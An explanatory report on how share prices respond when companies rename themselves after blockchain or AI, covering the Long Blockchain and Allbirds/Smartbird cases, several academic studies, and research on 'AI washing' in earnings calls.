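On December 21, 2017, with Bitcoin near its peak, Long Island Iced Tea Corp. announced that it would become Long Blockchain Corp. The drinks maker planned to shift its main business to blockchain, the shared digital ledger on which cryptocurrencies run. Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, in *The Impact of Blockchain Related Name Changes on Corporate Performance*, report that its share price rose almost 300%, while Robinson (2021), in *SEC sues three for insider trading linked to Long Blockchain*, gives more than 380%. The two figures probably refer to different times in trading. According to press reports cited by Ji and Jiang, the company kept focusing on iced tea and other drinks.

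Some people knew about the new name in advance. According to Newsday, the SEC alleged that Eric Watson, who controlled more than 30% of the company's shares, showed a draft of the press release to Oliver Barret-Lindsay, a friend and broker. Watson had signed a confidentiality agreement. Barret-Lindsay allegedly passed the news to Gannon Giguiere, a stock promoter, who bought 35,000 shares within hours and sold them within two hours of the announcement. The trade publication CFO reported his profit as $162,500, or about $4.64 a share.

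In February 2021, the SEC ended over-the-counter trading in the shares, citing the need to protect investors and the company's failure to file its annual and quarterly reports. It sued the three men that July. Barret-Lindsay and Giguiere had already pleaded guilty in 2019 to criminal charges over pump-and-dump schemes, in which promoters buy a cheap stock, talk it up and sell it to the buyers they attract. In January 2024, the SEC (2024) announced a final judgment against Giguiere, who agreed to pay $325,000, about twice the profit, without admitting or denying the allegations.

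The lawsuit concerned trading on secret information, so Giguiere's trade would have been just as illegal if the blockchain plan had been sound. Investors who bought at the top got no ruling on the name change itself.

Other companies turned to blockchain from equally unrelated businesses. Akyildirim and colleagues list a supplier of batteries and liquid for electronic cigarettes, and a seller of women's fitness clothing that became The Crypto Company. Shares in On-line, a London-listed investor in internet businesses, more than quadrupled on the news that it would become On-line Blockchain, according to MoneyWeek's *What's in a name?*.

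Riot Blockchain, which had developed veterinary products as Bioptix, is harder to classify. It paid more than $11 million for a company whose cryptocurrency mining equipment was reportedly worth about $2 million. One large shareholder had paid between $2.77 and $5.32 a share. Around the time of the name change, this investor's stake fell from 11.19% of the company to less than 2%, and by then the stock had climbed above $20. This looks like a name change made to sell shares, but Riot later became one of the largest bitcoin miners in the United States, so the name eventually fit its business.

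### How long the blockchain gains lasted

In *Riding the Blockchain Mania*, Stephanie Cheng, Gus De Franco, Haibo Jiang and Pengkai Lin studied companies' announcements instead of their names. They searched the 8-K forms that US companies filed from January 2009 to June 2018 to report important events, and found 736 that mentioned blockchain, Bitcoin or cryptocurrency. Their final sample was 82 companies. They called a company "speculative" if its first such filing showed no track record in blockchain and no significant commitment to it, and "existing" if the filing described something more solid, such as a product. Speculative companies made up 77% of the companies that filed, and drove the surge in filings after January 2017.

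Shares of speculative companies jumped in the seven days around the filing and lost most of the gain within 30 days, while shares of existing companies barely moved. *Riding the Mania of Blockchain* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) suggests that investors probably already knew about the existing companies' projects. That is reasonable, but it can't explain why the speculative companies' gains disappeared so quickly. The initial reaction was stronger when Bitcoin's returns were higher. Afterwards, both groups' shares tended to move with Bitcoin, but the speculative companies' shares did so less, so investors who bought them to share in Bitcoin's rise got less exposure to it.

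Other researchers used different samples. CXO Advisory's *Stock Returns Around Blockchain Investment Announcements* summarises a 2019 draft that covered 207 US stocks and found the effect mostly in "lottery-type" stocks, which are typically low-priced, volatile shares with a small chance of a huge gain. In *Blockchain hysteria*, Jain and Jain (2019) compared the ten companies they found that had added "blockchain" or "bitcoin" to their names with other companies held by blockchain funds. An economics lecturer's blog post, *The share market effects of naming companies after blockchain* (2019), quotes their results in detail. Akyildirim and colleagues collected 82 name changes in 13 countries. Only 31 of the new names referred to blockchain or cryptocurrency, and the other 51 served as a comparison group. Ji and Jiang studied 47 companies in the United States, mainland China and Hong Kong that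 had announced a move towards blockchain, a new name or both.

| Study | Sample | First gain | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and Jain | 10 renamed companies | 34% on days 0 and 1 | +81% over days 1 to 30, then −56% over days 61 to 120 |
| Ji and Jiang | 23 US companies, most not renamed | 81% on days 0 and 1 | +25% over days 2 to 29, then −25% over days 61 to 250 |
| Akyildirim and colleagues | 31 renamed companies | 32% by the next day | 3.5% left after 30 days |
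| *Riding the Blockchain Mania* | 82 US companies | A jump over seven days, for speculative companies only | Mostly gone within 30 days |
| CXO Advisory | 207 US stocks | 15% | A 10% reversal over the next month |

In Akyildirim and colleagues' data, nine-tenths of the premium for a crypto name had disappeared after 30 days, though they call the premium persistent. The average premium over the full six months was 0.78%, and the typical company did worse. At the longest horizon they tested, only 29% of the companies with crypto names still had a positive premium, compared with 45% of those with other new names. A few large winners must have held up the average. The companies with other new names gained 5.5% on the first day but lost that gain within 20 days.

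The ten companies in Jain and Jain's study kept their gains for longer, then lost more than half their value relative to the benchmark. The 2018 slump in cryptocurrencies doesn't easily explain the loss, because the benchmark consisted of other blockchain companies. Late buyers bore most of the loss. The abnormal return over the five days around the announcement was 101%, so many existing shareholders could hold their shares through the whole fall and still come out ahead.

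### Comparing the waves

In both waves, managers chose fashionable names when investors were most enthusiastic, and investors rewarded companies that had little business to match the name. Sharma and Paul (2021), in *Game of names*, found that crypto names brought larger gains in price and trading volume than other new names, especially when sentiment about cryptocurrencies was high. Akyildirim and colleagues found an average same-day jump of 53% for name changes in 2017, compared with 32% for their whole period. The pattern is older than the internet. Acadian gives the example of American Music Guild, a door-to-door seller of records and record players that renamed itself Space-Tone before going public. Its shares rose from 2 to 14 within a few weeks.

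Some companies later dropped "blockchain" from their names, as others had dropped ".com". The Canadian company Focused Capital II announced in August 2018 that it would become Fortress Blockchain, and by April 2019 it had applied to become Fortress Technologies.

The waves differ most in how long the gains lasted. The dot-com study found no reversal, while most of the blockchain studies found one within a month or a few months. One reason may be that Bitcoin peaked in December 2017, in the middle of the rush to rename, whereas stock prices kept rising for well over a year after companies added ".com" to their names in 1998.

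The buyers may have changed too. Fortune's *Companies’ Stocks Are Skyrocketing When They Pivot to Blockchain* (January 2018) reported that experienced day traders were buying renamed companies to profit from the surge, and that their buying drew in high-frequency traders and computer algorithms. These traders could make money without believing in the blockchain plan, as long as they sold before everyone else did. A price jump is therefore poor evidence that the buyers were naive, although someone is still left holding the shares when the price falls.

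The evidence on whether the underlying business matters is mixed. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau found that it made little difference for dot-com names, but investors in that wave reacted more strongly when a company also made other strategic investments than when it changed only its name. For blockchain, Cheng and co-authors found that only the speculative companies gained. *I am a blockchain too*, which covers 713 announcements around the world, also found higher returns for speculative ones.

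### Problems with small samples

The estimated gain tends to shrink as the sample grows. It was between 32% and 81% in the samples of 10 to 31 companies, 15% in the sample of 207 stocks, and about 5% on the day of the announcement in the sample of 713 announcements. Part of this decline is real, because changing a company's name is a bigger step than announcing a project, and the 713 include many larger companies and quieter months. But selection probably accounts for some of it. Ji and Jiang found their companies by searching the news, and a small company that renames itself is more likely to make the news if its share price has just tripled. Shares in their US companies had already risen 43% more than the market in the 14 trading days before the announcement. The news could have leaked, or companies could have been more likely to make announcements, and reporters to cover them, when the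 stock was already soaring.

Averages from a small sample become even less reliable when the sample is divided. Ji and Jiang report that US companies that changed their names gained 148% in two days, compared with 71% for those that didn't, and conclude that a new name by itself makes a significant difference. Their published averages are consistent with one another only if three of the 23 US companies changed their names. One of the three gained 286%, and the other two averaged 80%, barely more than the companies that kept their names.

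These two companies also show why adding up abnormal returns works badly over long periods. Their average CAR from day 61 to day 250 was −172%, although a shareholder cannot lose more than 100% of the purchase price. A buy-and-hold return would have avoided this problem.

Thin trading can also inflate the totals. If buyers pay $1.20 for a share and sellers receive $1.00, the recorded price may move between the two even if the company's value doesn't change. Each rise counts as +20% and each fall as −16.7%, so every round trip adds 3.3 percentage points to the sum. Akyildirim and colleagues excluded illiquid shares and companies worth less than $50 million. This makes their estimate more trustworthy, but it leaves out many of the companies where a label might matter most.

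The blockchain studies also do not independently confirm one another. Long Blockchain appears in all three name-change samples in the table. In addition, 16 of Ji and Jiang's 23 US companies made their announcements in December 2017 or January 2018. When shares all follow the price of Bitcoin, 16 announcements in two months provide much less information than 16 spread over a decade, so standard tests that treat them as separate events overstate how certain the result is.

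## What happens to the shares of companies that rename themselves after AI?

Most companies that renamed themselves after AI between 2023 and early 2026 seem to have gained little in share price. A few companies' shares rose sharply, then lost most of the gain within weeks or months. The biggest jump was at Allbirds, a maker of wool sneakers whose shares rose 582% in one day in April 2026. Its filings show how much of that jump the company turned into cash.

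### From Allbirds to Smartbird

Allbirds went public in 2021 at a valuation of $4.1 billion, but by 2026 it was losing money and no longer believed it could sustain its shoe business. On March 29, it agreed to sell that business, along with the Allbirds name, to an affiliate of the brand management company American Exchange Group for $39 million. That was about 1% of the company's peak market value in 2021, according to Fortune (2026).

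That left Allbirds listed but in need of a new business. On April 15, Allbirds (2026) announced that it would buy graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models, and rent out their computing power. An institutional investor had agreed to a $50 million convertible financing facility, a series of loans that the lender can exchange for shares, and the company expected to rename itself NewBird AI. By Acadian's figures, its market value rose from $22 million to $148 million, which works out to roughly $2.50 to $17 a share. The price peaked above $24 but was back below $10 by the end of the month, according to Financial Mail, a South African magazine.

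The plan seems unlikely to have been worth $126 million to shareholders, because the company had no experience in the business and was going to borrow money to buy equipment that its competitors could also buy. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Acadian, finds the size of the jump in the share price implausible given how little new information came with it. He has no reason to doubt that the change of direction was sincere, and he doesn't claim that the shares were too expensive afterwards.

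Allbirds completed the shoe sale on June 9, doubled the financing facility to $100 million on June 15, and then renamed itself Smartbird instead of NewBird AI. Its new chief executive, Nadia Carlsten, had launched Denmark's first AI supercomputer as head of the Danish Centre for AI Innovation. Constantin (2026) reported in *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* that the shares rose more than 50% on the morning of June 17 before pulling back, and that the company had not yet built any infrastructure or signed any customers.

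Smartbird did have one customer. In April, it had bought servers for about $2.8 million and leased them for three years to a subsidiary of QumulusAI, according to Allbirds' *Form 8-K/A* (2026). The lease resembles a loan, because Smartbird pays for the servers at the start and gets back about $3.7 million over three years if the customer also exercises its option to buy them at the end. That is a return of very roughly 17% a year before overheads, while the notes that paid for the servers cost about 15% a year, including their discount. Accounting rules let the company book the servers' whole value as revenue at once, so Smartbird's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to June 30 shows $2.8 million of revenue and exactly the same amount of costs. Administrative and other overheads came to another $10.7 million.

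Smartbird now offers to build and run private AI clusters for organisations such as hospitals, drug companies and public agencies. It says it will buy equipment only when a customer has ordered it, which makes an expensive failure less likely but also means the company will have little visible business until orders come. At the end of June, it had $37.4 million in cash and no property or equipment on its balance sheet, because it had leased its only servers to a customer.

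The shares closed at $2.14 on October 28, giving the company a market value of $25.3 million, according to *BIRD · Smartbird, Inc. · Debt* (2026) on the data site Equibles. Shareholders had also received a special dividend of 31 cents a share from the shoe sale. An investor who had held the stock since before the April announcement therefore had about $2.45 for every $2.50 it was worth then, and one who bought at $17 and kept the shares had lost 86%.

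Smartbird doesn't fit the definition of pseudo-AI well. It hired someone who knows the field, owns AI servers, and describes the new business in its filings as "highly speculative, uncertain, unproven". Anyone who read the filings knew what they were buying, but few investors seem to have read them, given the share price in April.

### How a price jump becomes cash

Allbirds itself could profit from the jump in its share price only by selling something, and it arranged two ways to do so.

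The simpler one was an "at-the-market" programme, in which a broker sells newly issued shares on the exchange, a few at a time, at the current market price. On April 28, less than two weeks after the jump, the company hired the broker Chardan to sell up to $50 million of stock. On June 11, it raised the limit to $98.1 million. By June 30, it had sold 2,590,758 new shares, equal to 30% of the shares that existed in March, and received $15.4 million after costs, or $5.96 a share. At the old price of $2.50, the same shares would have brought in about $6.5 million at most, so the higher price gave the company roughly $9 million more.

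Allbirds sold its new shares at prices far below the peak. It seems to have sold most of them in June rather than during the April surge. The number of shares averaged 9.16 million over the quarter but had reached 11.81 million by the end, so the typical new share was no more than about two weeks old on June 30. This suggests that most of the sales took place in the days around the change of name to Smartbird, when the price jumped for the second time.

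The convertible notes are more complicated. The lender pays $95 for every $100 of notes, earns 12% interest and gets the $100 back after two years, unless it chooses to take shares instead. The price at which it can do so depends on three numbers:

- The ordinary conversion price is 120% of the share price before the company filed its first proxy papers for the shoe sale, or 120% of the price just before the lender bought that batch of notes, whichever is lower. With the stock at about $2.50 beforehand, this comes to roughly $3.
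- If the stock later falls, the lender can use 93% of the lowest daily average price over the previous ten trading days.
- The lender always gets the lower of the two.

The table shows what $1 million of notes, for which the lender paid $950,000, would bring at different share prices. It assumes that the price has been steady for ten days and that the lender can sell without moving it.

| Share price | Conversion price | Shares received | Market value |
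|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | $3.00 | 333,000 | $5.7m |
| $6 | $3.00 | 333,000 | $2.0m |
| $2 | $1.86 | 538,000 | $1.08m |

The lender gains a lot if the enthusiasm lasts and still profits if it doesn't. Other shareholders bear the cost, because the company gives up shares for much less than their market price or, after a fall, has to issue more of them. If the lender sells those shares, it can push down the market price and, with it, the next conversion price.

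The lender can't own more than 4.99% of the ordinary class A shares at any time, so it has to convert and sell in small batches. It also needs enough buyers. Converting all the notes it held on June 30 at October's price would produce about 4.1 million shares, but only 129,000 traded on October 28.

The headline figure for the financing was also misleading. Allbirds could count on only $5.25 million of the original $50 million, and $2 million of that depended on a shareholder vote. The lender could choose whether to provide the rest. It bought $3.25 million of notes in April and another $5 million on June 4, which left $41.75 million of the original amount unused, according to Allbirds' *Form 8-K* (2026). Eleven days later, the company "doubled" its financing by enlarging the lender's option, but received no extra cash. By June 30, the lender had put in $8.25 million before the discount,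 of which Allbirds kept about $7.3 million after costs.

The size of this option should have worried anyone buying shares at $17. If the lender had taken all $50 million of notes and converted them at $3, it would have received nearly 17 million shares, about twice as many as already existed.

The two sources had together raised about $22.7 million for the AI plan by the end of June, and the company had spent $2.8 million of it on servers. In its first-quarter report, the company had warned of "substantial doubt" that it could stay in business for another year. It withdrew the warning in August, citing the shoe sale, the notes, the share sales, cost cuts and the AI strategy.

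### Who sold, and who voted

The company is the largest identifiable seller. The lender had not converted any of its notes into shares by June 30, when all of them were still outstanding, and the total number of shares barely changed between then and August 10. Employees exercised about 37,000 options at an average price of $1.48. Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, convert into ordinary shares when sold, and only 52,401 of 2.5 million converted in the second quarter. Their holders therefore can't have sold many of them during either jump, although some may also have sold ordinary shares.

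The other sellers were ordinary shareholders and traders, whose names don't appear in the company's accounts. They probably did best. Those who kept their Allbirds shares gained nothing, although the earlier model of an overpriced share sale predicts that old shareholders gain at the expense of new ones. The buyers of the 2.6 million new shares paid $15.4 million for stock worth about $6.3 million in October, including the dividend. Their $9 million loss has not added to the value of the older shares, perhaps because investors think overheads have consumed the money or will.

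The shareholders approved all this almost unanimously. Allbirds needed their consent to sell the shoe business and, under Nasdaq's rules, to let the lender convert notes into more than 19.99% of the company. Both proposals received 26.9 million votes, with fewer than 30,000 against. Owners of Class B shares held about four-fifths of the voting power, so they could have decided both votes alone. The company had also planned to let only people who owned shares on April 13, two days before the announcement, vote. Under that plan, people who bought during the jump could not have voted, even though the new shares would dilute their holdings.

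The US securities regulator generally requires only that a listed company disclose a big change of direction, as Chauhan explained for Reuters, though stock exchanges and index providers have their own rules. Nasdaq reportedly began to require shareholder votes in some cases when companies turned to hoarding cryptocurrency.

### Four smaller companies

Myseum, a social media firm, announced soon after Allbirds that it would become Myseum.AI, and its stock rose 129%. According to Acadian, its annual revenue was $550 (in dollars, not thousands).

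Hoth Therapeutics was developing a skin drug and had no revenue when it said in May 2026 that it would move into AI infrastructure and chips. On May 28, its first day of trading as Rocket One, its shares rose 39% to $1.90. The company was worth about $26 million and had published no financial projections or funding plans. The AI plan was already public, which helps separate the effect of the new name from that of the plan, but investors may have been attracted by space at least as much as by AI. The new name refers to rockets, and the company had said the day before that it would build AI systems for satellites. Small space stocks had also been rallying since SpaceX published its stock market listing documents the previous week.

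The Singing Machine Company sold karaoke machines until it became Algorhythm Holdings in September 2024. Lamont, writing for Acadian, lists this among the name changes that, as far as he knows, did not bring a striking rise in the share price. The shares jumped later, after the company left karaoke and bought SemiCab, whose software is meant to reduce the distance trucks drive empty. According to Financial Mail, the stock tripled while shares in much larger logistics companies fell 15% to 25%, but by April 2026 no product had shipped and the price had returned to its karaoke-era level. If that is right, investors ignored the AI name and reacted to a specific claim about what the technology could do.

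Qualigen Therapeutics, which was at risk of being delisted from Nasdaq, renamed itself AIxCrypto Holdings two months after promoting cancer patents. GMT8 Press' *As soon as a name change, will it take off?* reported in May 2026 that the company's stock had doubled and then fallen to more than 30% below its starting price.

### Renames with a business behind them

Some former cryptocurrency miners are in a much stronger position. Mining companies already have a large power supply and a site to use it on, which are what AI data centres need most and often wait years for. Cipher Mining became Cipher Digital in February 2026, and its market value later rose by more than $3 billion, or about 50%, to almost $10 billion. The increase was about 25 times Allbirds' one-day gain, and the rebrand attracted far less ridicule. Farran (2026), in *AI Rebrands*, considers the move more convincing than most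 because the largest cloud companies want this kind of capacity.

Contracts make the difference, not the name. Bitdeer, another miner, kept its old name. In November 2026, it announced a 16-year lease worth $4.7 billion for AI and other heavy computing at a single site, and it had about $2.9 billion of AI cloud orders still to deliver, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitdeer Q3 2026 earnings* (2026). It was still making a loss, but contracts of this size give investors something to value, and outsiders can later check whether the customers paid. Smartbird's only lease is worth less than a thousandth as much as Bitdeer's.

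Other cases are harder to judge. Ault Alliance became Hyperscale Data in 2024 and describes itself as an AI data centre company. In November 2026, Hyperscale Data (2026) reported preliminary third-quarter revenue of about $45 million, up 84% on the previous quarter. That is a real business, but total revenue does not show how much comes from AI.

### Four counts of renamed companies

Individual cases attract attention because they are extreme. Four analyses of whole groups of companies found less dramatic results, though they disagree.

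Lamont found 33 AI-themed name changes on major US exchanges from 2023 to April 2026: four in 2023, seven in 2024, 17 in 2025 and five in 2026. Many of the companies had been named after the previous fashion. The NFT Gaming Company, for instance, became Gaxos.ai, and Global Mofy Metaverse became Global Mofy AI. As far as he knows, none of the 11 examples he lists rose spectacularly, unlike Allbirds and Myseum. He suggests that Allbirds rose so much because it was already a household name and a former market favourite, which made it an ideal meme stock (a share that small investors buy because everyone is talking about it).

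The Financial Times counted at least 27 US-listed companies that had rebranded around AI since 2023, according to Keenable's *Rename pops of 129–582% in a day, but the gains mostly melt* (2026), an automatically generated survey of web sources. At their peaks, the companies were together worth $8.7 billion (106%) more than in the week before they rebranded. By July 2026, more than half of that gain had disappeared, and seven of the companies were worth less than before they rebranded. Farran gives the same totals for at least 28 companies.

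Research at the University of Utah covered companies that announced AI-related changes, whether or not they renamed themselves. On average, these companies outperformed the market, and their lead peaked at more than 53% around day 76, Keenable reports.

The fourth count, a sample of 870 companies that have changed their names since 2017, has the worst results. GMT8 Press describes the sample but does not say who compiled it. The median stock was down 2% after a month, the average was down 18% after a year, and about two-thirds underperformed.

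| Count | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acadian | 33 AI name changes on major US exchanges | No spectacular rise in the 11 examples; 582% and 129% in a day for two others |
| Financial Times | At least 27 AI rebrands | +106% in combined value at the peaks, over half of it later lost |
| University of Utah | Companies announcing AI-related changes, renamed or not | Average lead over the market peaked above 53% near day 76 |
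| 870-company sample | Name changes since 2017 | Median −2% after a month, average −18% after a year |

Part of the disagreement comes from which companies are in each group. The 870 companies include some that changed their names after a merger, a scandal or a new strategy unrelated to AI, so their results describe name changes in general. Struggling companies are also more likely to want a new name, and many would have lost value anyway. A fairer test would compare each renamed company with a similar one that was equally short of cash but kept its name.

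The difference between averages and medians explains more of it. Even if the shares of the other 31 companies on Lamont's list had not moved on the day of their announcements, Allbirds and Myseum would have brought the average gain for all 33 to about 22%, while the median would have been zero. The Utah figure is also an average, so a few big winners could account for much of it.

The 106% has a different problem. It measures each company at its peak, which makes any volatile share look good. Suppose a share costs $1 and, each month, gains half its value or loses half with equal odds. After two months it is worth $2.25, $0.75, $0.75 or $0.25, an average of exactly $1, so $1 was a fair price. But the highest price along the way averages $1.44. A newspaper that measured a large group of such shares at their peaks would report that they had risen 44% on average and then lost the whole gain.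 The rise and fall in the Financial Times count is probably larger than chance alone would produce, but some of it would have appeared even if investors had priced every company correctly. Choosing the best day after the fact, as with day 76 in the Utah work, exaggerates the result in the same way.

Market value can also rise while shareholders lose money, because it includes any new shares the company has sold. Smartbird's market value was $25.3 million in October 2026, up from $22 million before its AI announcement, so it would count as a gainer even though each share was worth less. The finding that only seven of the companies had fallen below their starting value may therefore understate how many lost money for shareholders, particularly since companies sell new shares when their price is high.

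The combined total also gives most weight to the largest companies. The group gained $8.7 billion, or 106%, so it was worth about $8.2 billion at the start. Cipher was worth about $6.6 billion before its rise. If it is in the count, as Farran's account suggests, one former miner with a real data centre business made up about four-fifths of the group's starting value, and the total is a poor guide to how companies like Qualigen or Hoth performed.

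These figures are consistent once the definitions are clear. Most AI renames produce no dramatic jump in the share price, a few produce a huge one, and investors who buy after a huge jump usually lose money. We don't yet know whether the typical renamed company's shares do better or worse over a year than those of a similar company. That will be hard to answer soon, because there are about 30 renamed companies, most of them are tiny, and many changed their names only in 2025.

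### Noise or a warning?

Lamont's figures appeared in a good deal of commentary about an AI bubble. GMT8 Press quoted him as calling renames a signal of a bubble, but in his article he wrote of "a possible AI bubble" and called the signal "pretty noisy". The companies are tiny, and the prices of tiny companies move strangely in any year. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, was worth $4.8 trillion when he wrote, about 32,000 times as much as Allbirds after its jump. He considers name changes, like Super Bowl advertisements, a colourful but fairly unimportant symptom.

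Others take the renames more seriously. Philip Petersen, chief investment strategist at IG Wealth Management, told GMT8 Press that frequent rebranding has often been a sign of extreme investment frenzy. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, thought Allbirds was probably hoping for a share of the money pouring into AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *With Allbirds AI pivot, a familiar strategy takes flight* (2026). On that view, the renames matter because they indicate how much money is being invested carelessly, even if each company collects little of it.

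Lamont partly agrees. In 1999, investors overvalued everything connected with the internet, including shares in Cisco, which made internet equipment. One clue was the wild trading in obscure internet stocks that had almost nothing else in common with Cisco. To test whether a jump in a share price reflects news about a business or only the appeal of a word, Lamont looks at companies that had the word in their names all along. He finds gains that no change of strategy can explain. Shares in Greenland Technologies, an industrial machinery company in New Jersey, rose 24% in January 2026 on news about the territory of Greenland. Shares in several companies with "quantum" in their names soared in late 2024, though the companies had nothing to do with quantum computing.

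He concluded in April 2026 that the market was probably not in a bubble but was "getting frothy, at least at its fringes". He gave most weight to how many new shares companies were issuing across the whole market, which had not yet surged. SpaceX published its listing documents a month later, so that indicator may have changed since.

The low number of AI renames is weaker grounds for calm than it seems, because the count leaves out the over-the-counter market. Lamont found 17 in 2025, counting only companies on the major exchanges. That is far fewer than the 95 dot-com renames that Cooper and colleagues studied from 1998 and 1999, but almost all of those 95 companies traded over the counter. A search of that market could turn up many more AI renames.

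## How do investors price what ordinary companies say about AI?

When the managers of an ordinary US company say more than usual about AI on an earnings call, its shares gain about 0.25% more over three days than they otherwise would. For a company worth $2 billion, that is $5 million. The estimate comes from *AI Washing*, in which Li compared what listed companies say about AI with how many people they employ to work on it. The gain is tiny compared with the jumps that followed some name changes, but far more companies can get it. Whether the gain lasts is less certain than the study's abstract suggests. Other researchers have found that some AI announcements have no effect on share prices or even lower them.

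### What the statements are about

Most of what large companies write about AI doesn't describe AI they are using. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, searched 33,064 filings by companies that belonged to the S&P 500 at some point from 2017 to 2025 and found 26,279 passages about AI. A passage counted as "operational" only if it specified who in the company was already using which AI technology, and for what purpose. From 2017–2022 to 2023–2025, AI passages per filing rose 6.3-fold but operational ones rose only 3.3-fold, so the operational share fell from about 26% to 13%.

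Companies reported more use of AI, but their general remarks about it increased much faster. Plans and pilot projects account for little of the overall increase. A general remark, such as a warning that AI could help hackers or competitors, may still be useful to investors even though it reveals nothing about the company's own technology.

Companies that mention AI are also more likely to have AI capabilities. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024) reports that companies with a higher proportion of AI-skilled employees are significantly more likely to disclose information about AI, as are larger, younger and more highly valued companies. A sudden increase in how much a company talks about AI is harder to interpret.

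### Comparing words with staff

Li's sample covers 721 US companies from the start of 2016 to mid-2024, a total of 20,135 company-quarters. Li excluded the information and technology industries to focus on companies that use AI in their business rather than sell it. Li also excluded companies that never mentioned AI and those with fewer than 100 employees in the résumé data.

To measure AI talk, Li trained a program on each year's earnings calls to find the 100 terms that managers used most similarly to "AI". ChatGPT then read the passages containing those terms in the managers' prepared remarks and answered eight questions about each. Li kept only passages about current, in-house AI investment that required employees with AI skills. The score is

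AI talk = 100 × (sum of each term's mentions × its similarity to "AI") / total words.

Suppose a manager reads out 3,000 words and mentions "machine learning" twice, and the term has a similarity of 0.8. The score is 100 × (2 × 0.8) / 3,000 = 0.053, almost exactly one standard deviation in Li's data. At least three-quarters of the calls score zero, so "one standard deviation more talk" can mean that a company went from not mentioning AI to mentioning it twice.

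For AI investment, Li used résumé data from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs:

AI investment = 100 × (current AI-related positions) / (all positions with descriptions in the previous quarter).

A position counts as AI-related if its description contains at least one of that year's AI terms. The average company has 39 such positions per 10,000, but the median company has about four, and the standard deviation is 123. Companies that ever had AI staff were much larger in 2016 than those that never did, with typical sales about four times as high. Fashion may affect this measure too, because employees may start adding AI terms to their résumés when those terms become popular.

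### Does talk lead to hiring?

Companies that talk more about AI later employ more AI staff. A company that scored one standard deviation higher on AI talk in each of the previous eight quarters had about 83 more AI positions per 10,000.

But when Li compared each company only with its own average, this relationship disappeared. The same amount of extra talk was followed by less than one additional AI position per 10,000. A large bank might always have mentioned AI and employed many AI specialists, while a small restaurant chain did neither. Comparing the two would suggest that talk predicts AI staff. If the bank then doubled its mentions and hired nobody, investors would have learned nothing about its plans from the extra talk. Much of the link across companies seems to reflect lasting differences such as size and research spending.

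The estimates are quite precise. For any one quarter of extra talk about AI, the upper end of the usual margin of error is below two additional AI positions per 10,000. But one quarter's talk is a noisy measure, because whether a manager mentions AI twice or not at all may depend on who wrote the speech. This noise pushes the estimated effect towards zero.

The test is also weak because a company can truthfully describe its current AI team without promising to hire anyone else, and can mention the same team in some quarters and not in others. Li's revised results, on a poster for the 2026 meeting of the American Finance Association, are based on companies' stated plans for in-house AI. Plans are a fairer test, but such talk again did not predict more AI staff within the same company.

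Companies may have followed through on their AI talk more often in the past. When Li split the sample around 2019, extra talk over eight quarters was associated with about 40 more AI positions per 10,000 in the earlier period. In the later period the figure was only about six, and no single quarter's effect was statistically significant. The earlier figure rests on little data, because Li's calls begin in 2016 and the test needs eight quarters of previous talk, so it cannot start before 2018. Both figures are higher than the estimate for the whole period, which suggests that the result depends a good deal on which years define a company's usual level.

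If the change is real, one possible reason is imitation. In 2018, a manager outside the technology industry who brought up AI probably had a project to discuss, but by 2023 analysts expected managers to bring it up. Another possible reason is that more companies could rent AI models and no longer needed their own specialists. Li tried to remove companies that outsourced their AI, but could identify them only if the manager mentioned an outside supplier.

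Patents provide a check on the staffing measure. One standard deviation more AI staff was followed by roughly a quarter more AI patents, and those patents were also worth more and cited more often. More talk about AI was followed by about 3% fewer AI patents. Li calls talk an insignificant predictor in the paper's introduction, but the table shows a small, statistically significant negative effect. That effect may reflect timing rather than talk getting in the way of invention. Li could count only patents granted by the end of 2023, and patents often take years to be granted, so much of the work companies described in 2022 and 2023 could not appear yet.

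### What the share prices show

Li measured returns relative to the market, both over the three days around earnings announcements (CAR) and over longer periods (BHAR). The text gives the three-day gain from talk about AI as 0.25 basis points, or 0.0025%, which would be worth only $50,000 to a company with a market value of $2 billion. The correct figure appears to be 0.25%, because the table's other results make sense only in percent. In the same column, a one-standard-deviation earnings surprise goes with a move of about 1, and good results plausibly lift a share by 1% but not by a hundredth of 1%. The poster confirms that the unit is percent, giving the gain as 0.2%.

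The long-run results depend on whether a company had AI staff after it talked about AI. Li flagged the talk as "washing" if the company had no AI-related positions in any of the next four quarters. The figures below correspond to a one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk, with the full set of controls, such as size and profitability.

| Period after the announcement | Some AI staff later | Difference if none | No AI staff later |
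|---|---|---|---|
| Three days around it | +0.25% | −0.13 points | +0.13% |
| 180 days | +0.87% | −0.88 points | −0.01% |
| 270 days | +1.47% | −2.04 points | −0.57% |
| 360 days | +1.39% | −2.56 points | −1.16% |

Li writes in the abstract that "only AI walk is correlated with superior long-run stock performance", where "AI walk" means AI investment. This is too strong, because AI talk also had a positive coefficient at every long-run horizon. Talk was associated with slightly better returns for a year, except at companies that had no AI staff afterwards, which underperformed.

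Even the 1.16% loss for those companies is uncertain. The 2.56-point difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the loss itself differs from zero. If the two groups are treated as independent, the loss has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Without the control variables, the difference at 360 days shrinks from 2.56 points to 0.75 and is no longer significant.

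The timing of the three-day gain is unclear because Li's table dates the AI talk one quarter before the return. This may only reflect labelling, since companies discuss each quarter's results during the following quarter. If the dates are literal, the 0.25% gain came around the next earnings call and cannot be an immediate response to what managers said on the earlier one.

The poster reports that gains from talk fade and turn into a loss of 1.9% within a year. If this covers all talk, then changing the definition of talk from current investment to future plans turned a long-run gain into a loss. Plans may well disappoint investors more easily than descriptions of existing work do, but the result is not yet firm because its sign depends on the definition.

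### Problems with hindsight

An investor listening to a call can't know whether the company will have AI staff over the next year, so no one could have earned the returns in the last column of the table by betting against unsupported talk.

More importantly, judging a company's AI talk by its later hiring can make an honest company look like a fraud. Suppose a manufacturer announces an AI project in January, loses its biggest customer in June and cancels the project to save money. Its shares fall and it hires no AI staff. Li's method would record unsupported talk followed by a price decline, although the lost customer caused both the decline and the lack of hiring. Li measures AI hiring and returns over the same year, so the method can't distinguish a decline caused by empty talk from one caused by a separate setback.

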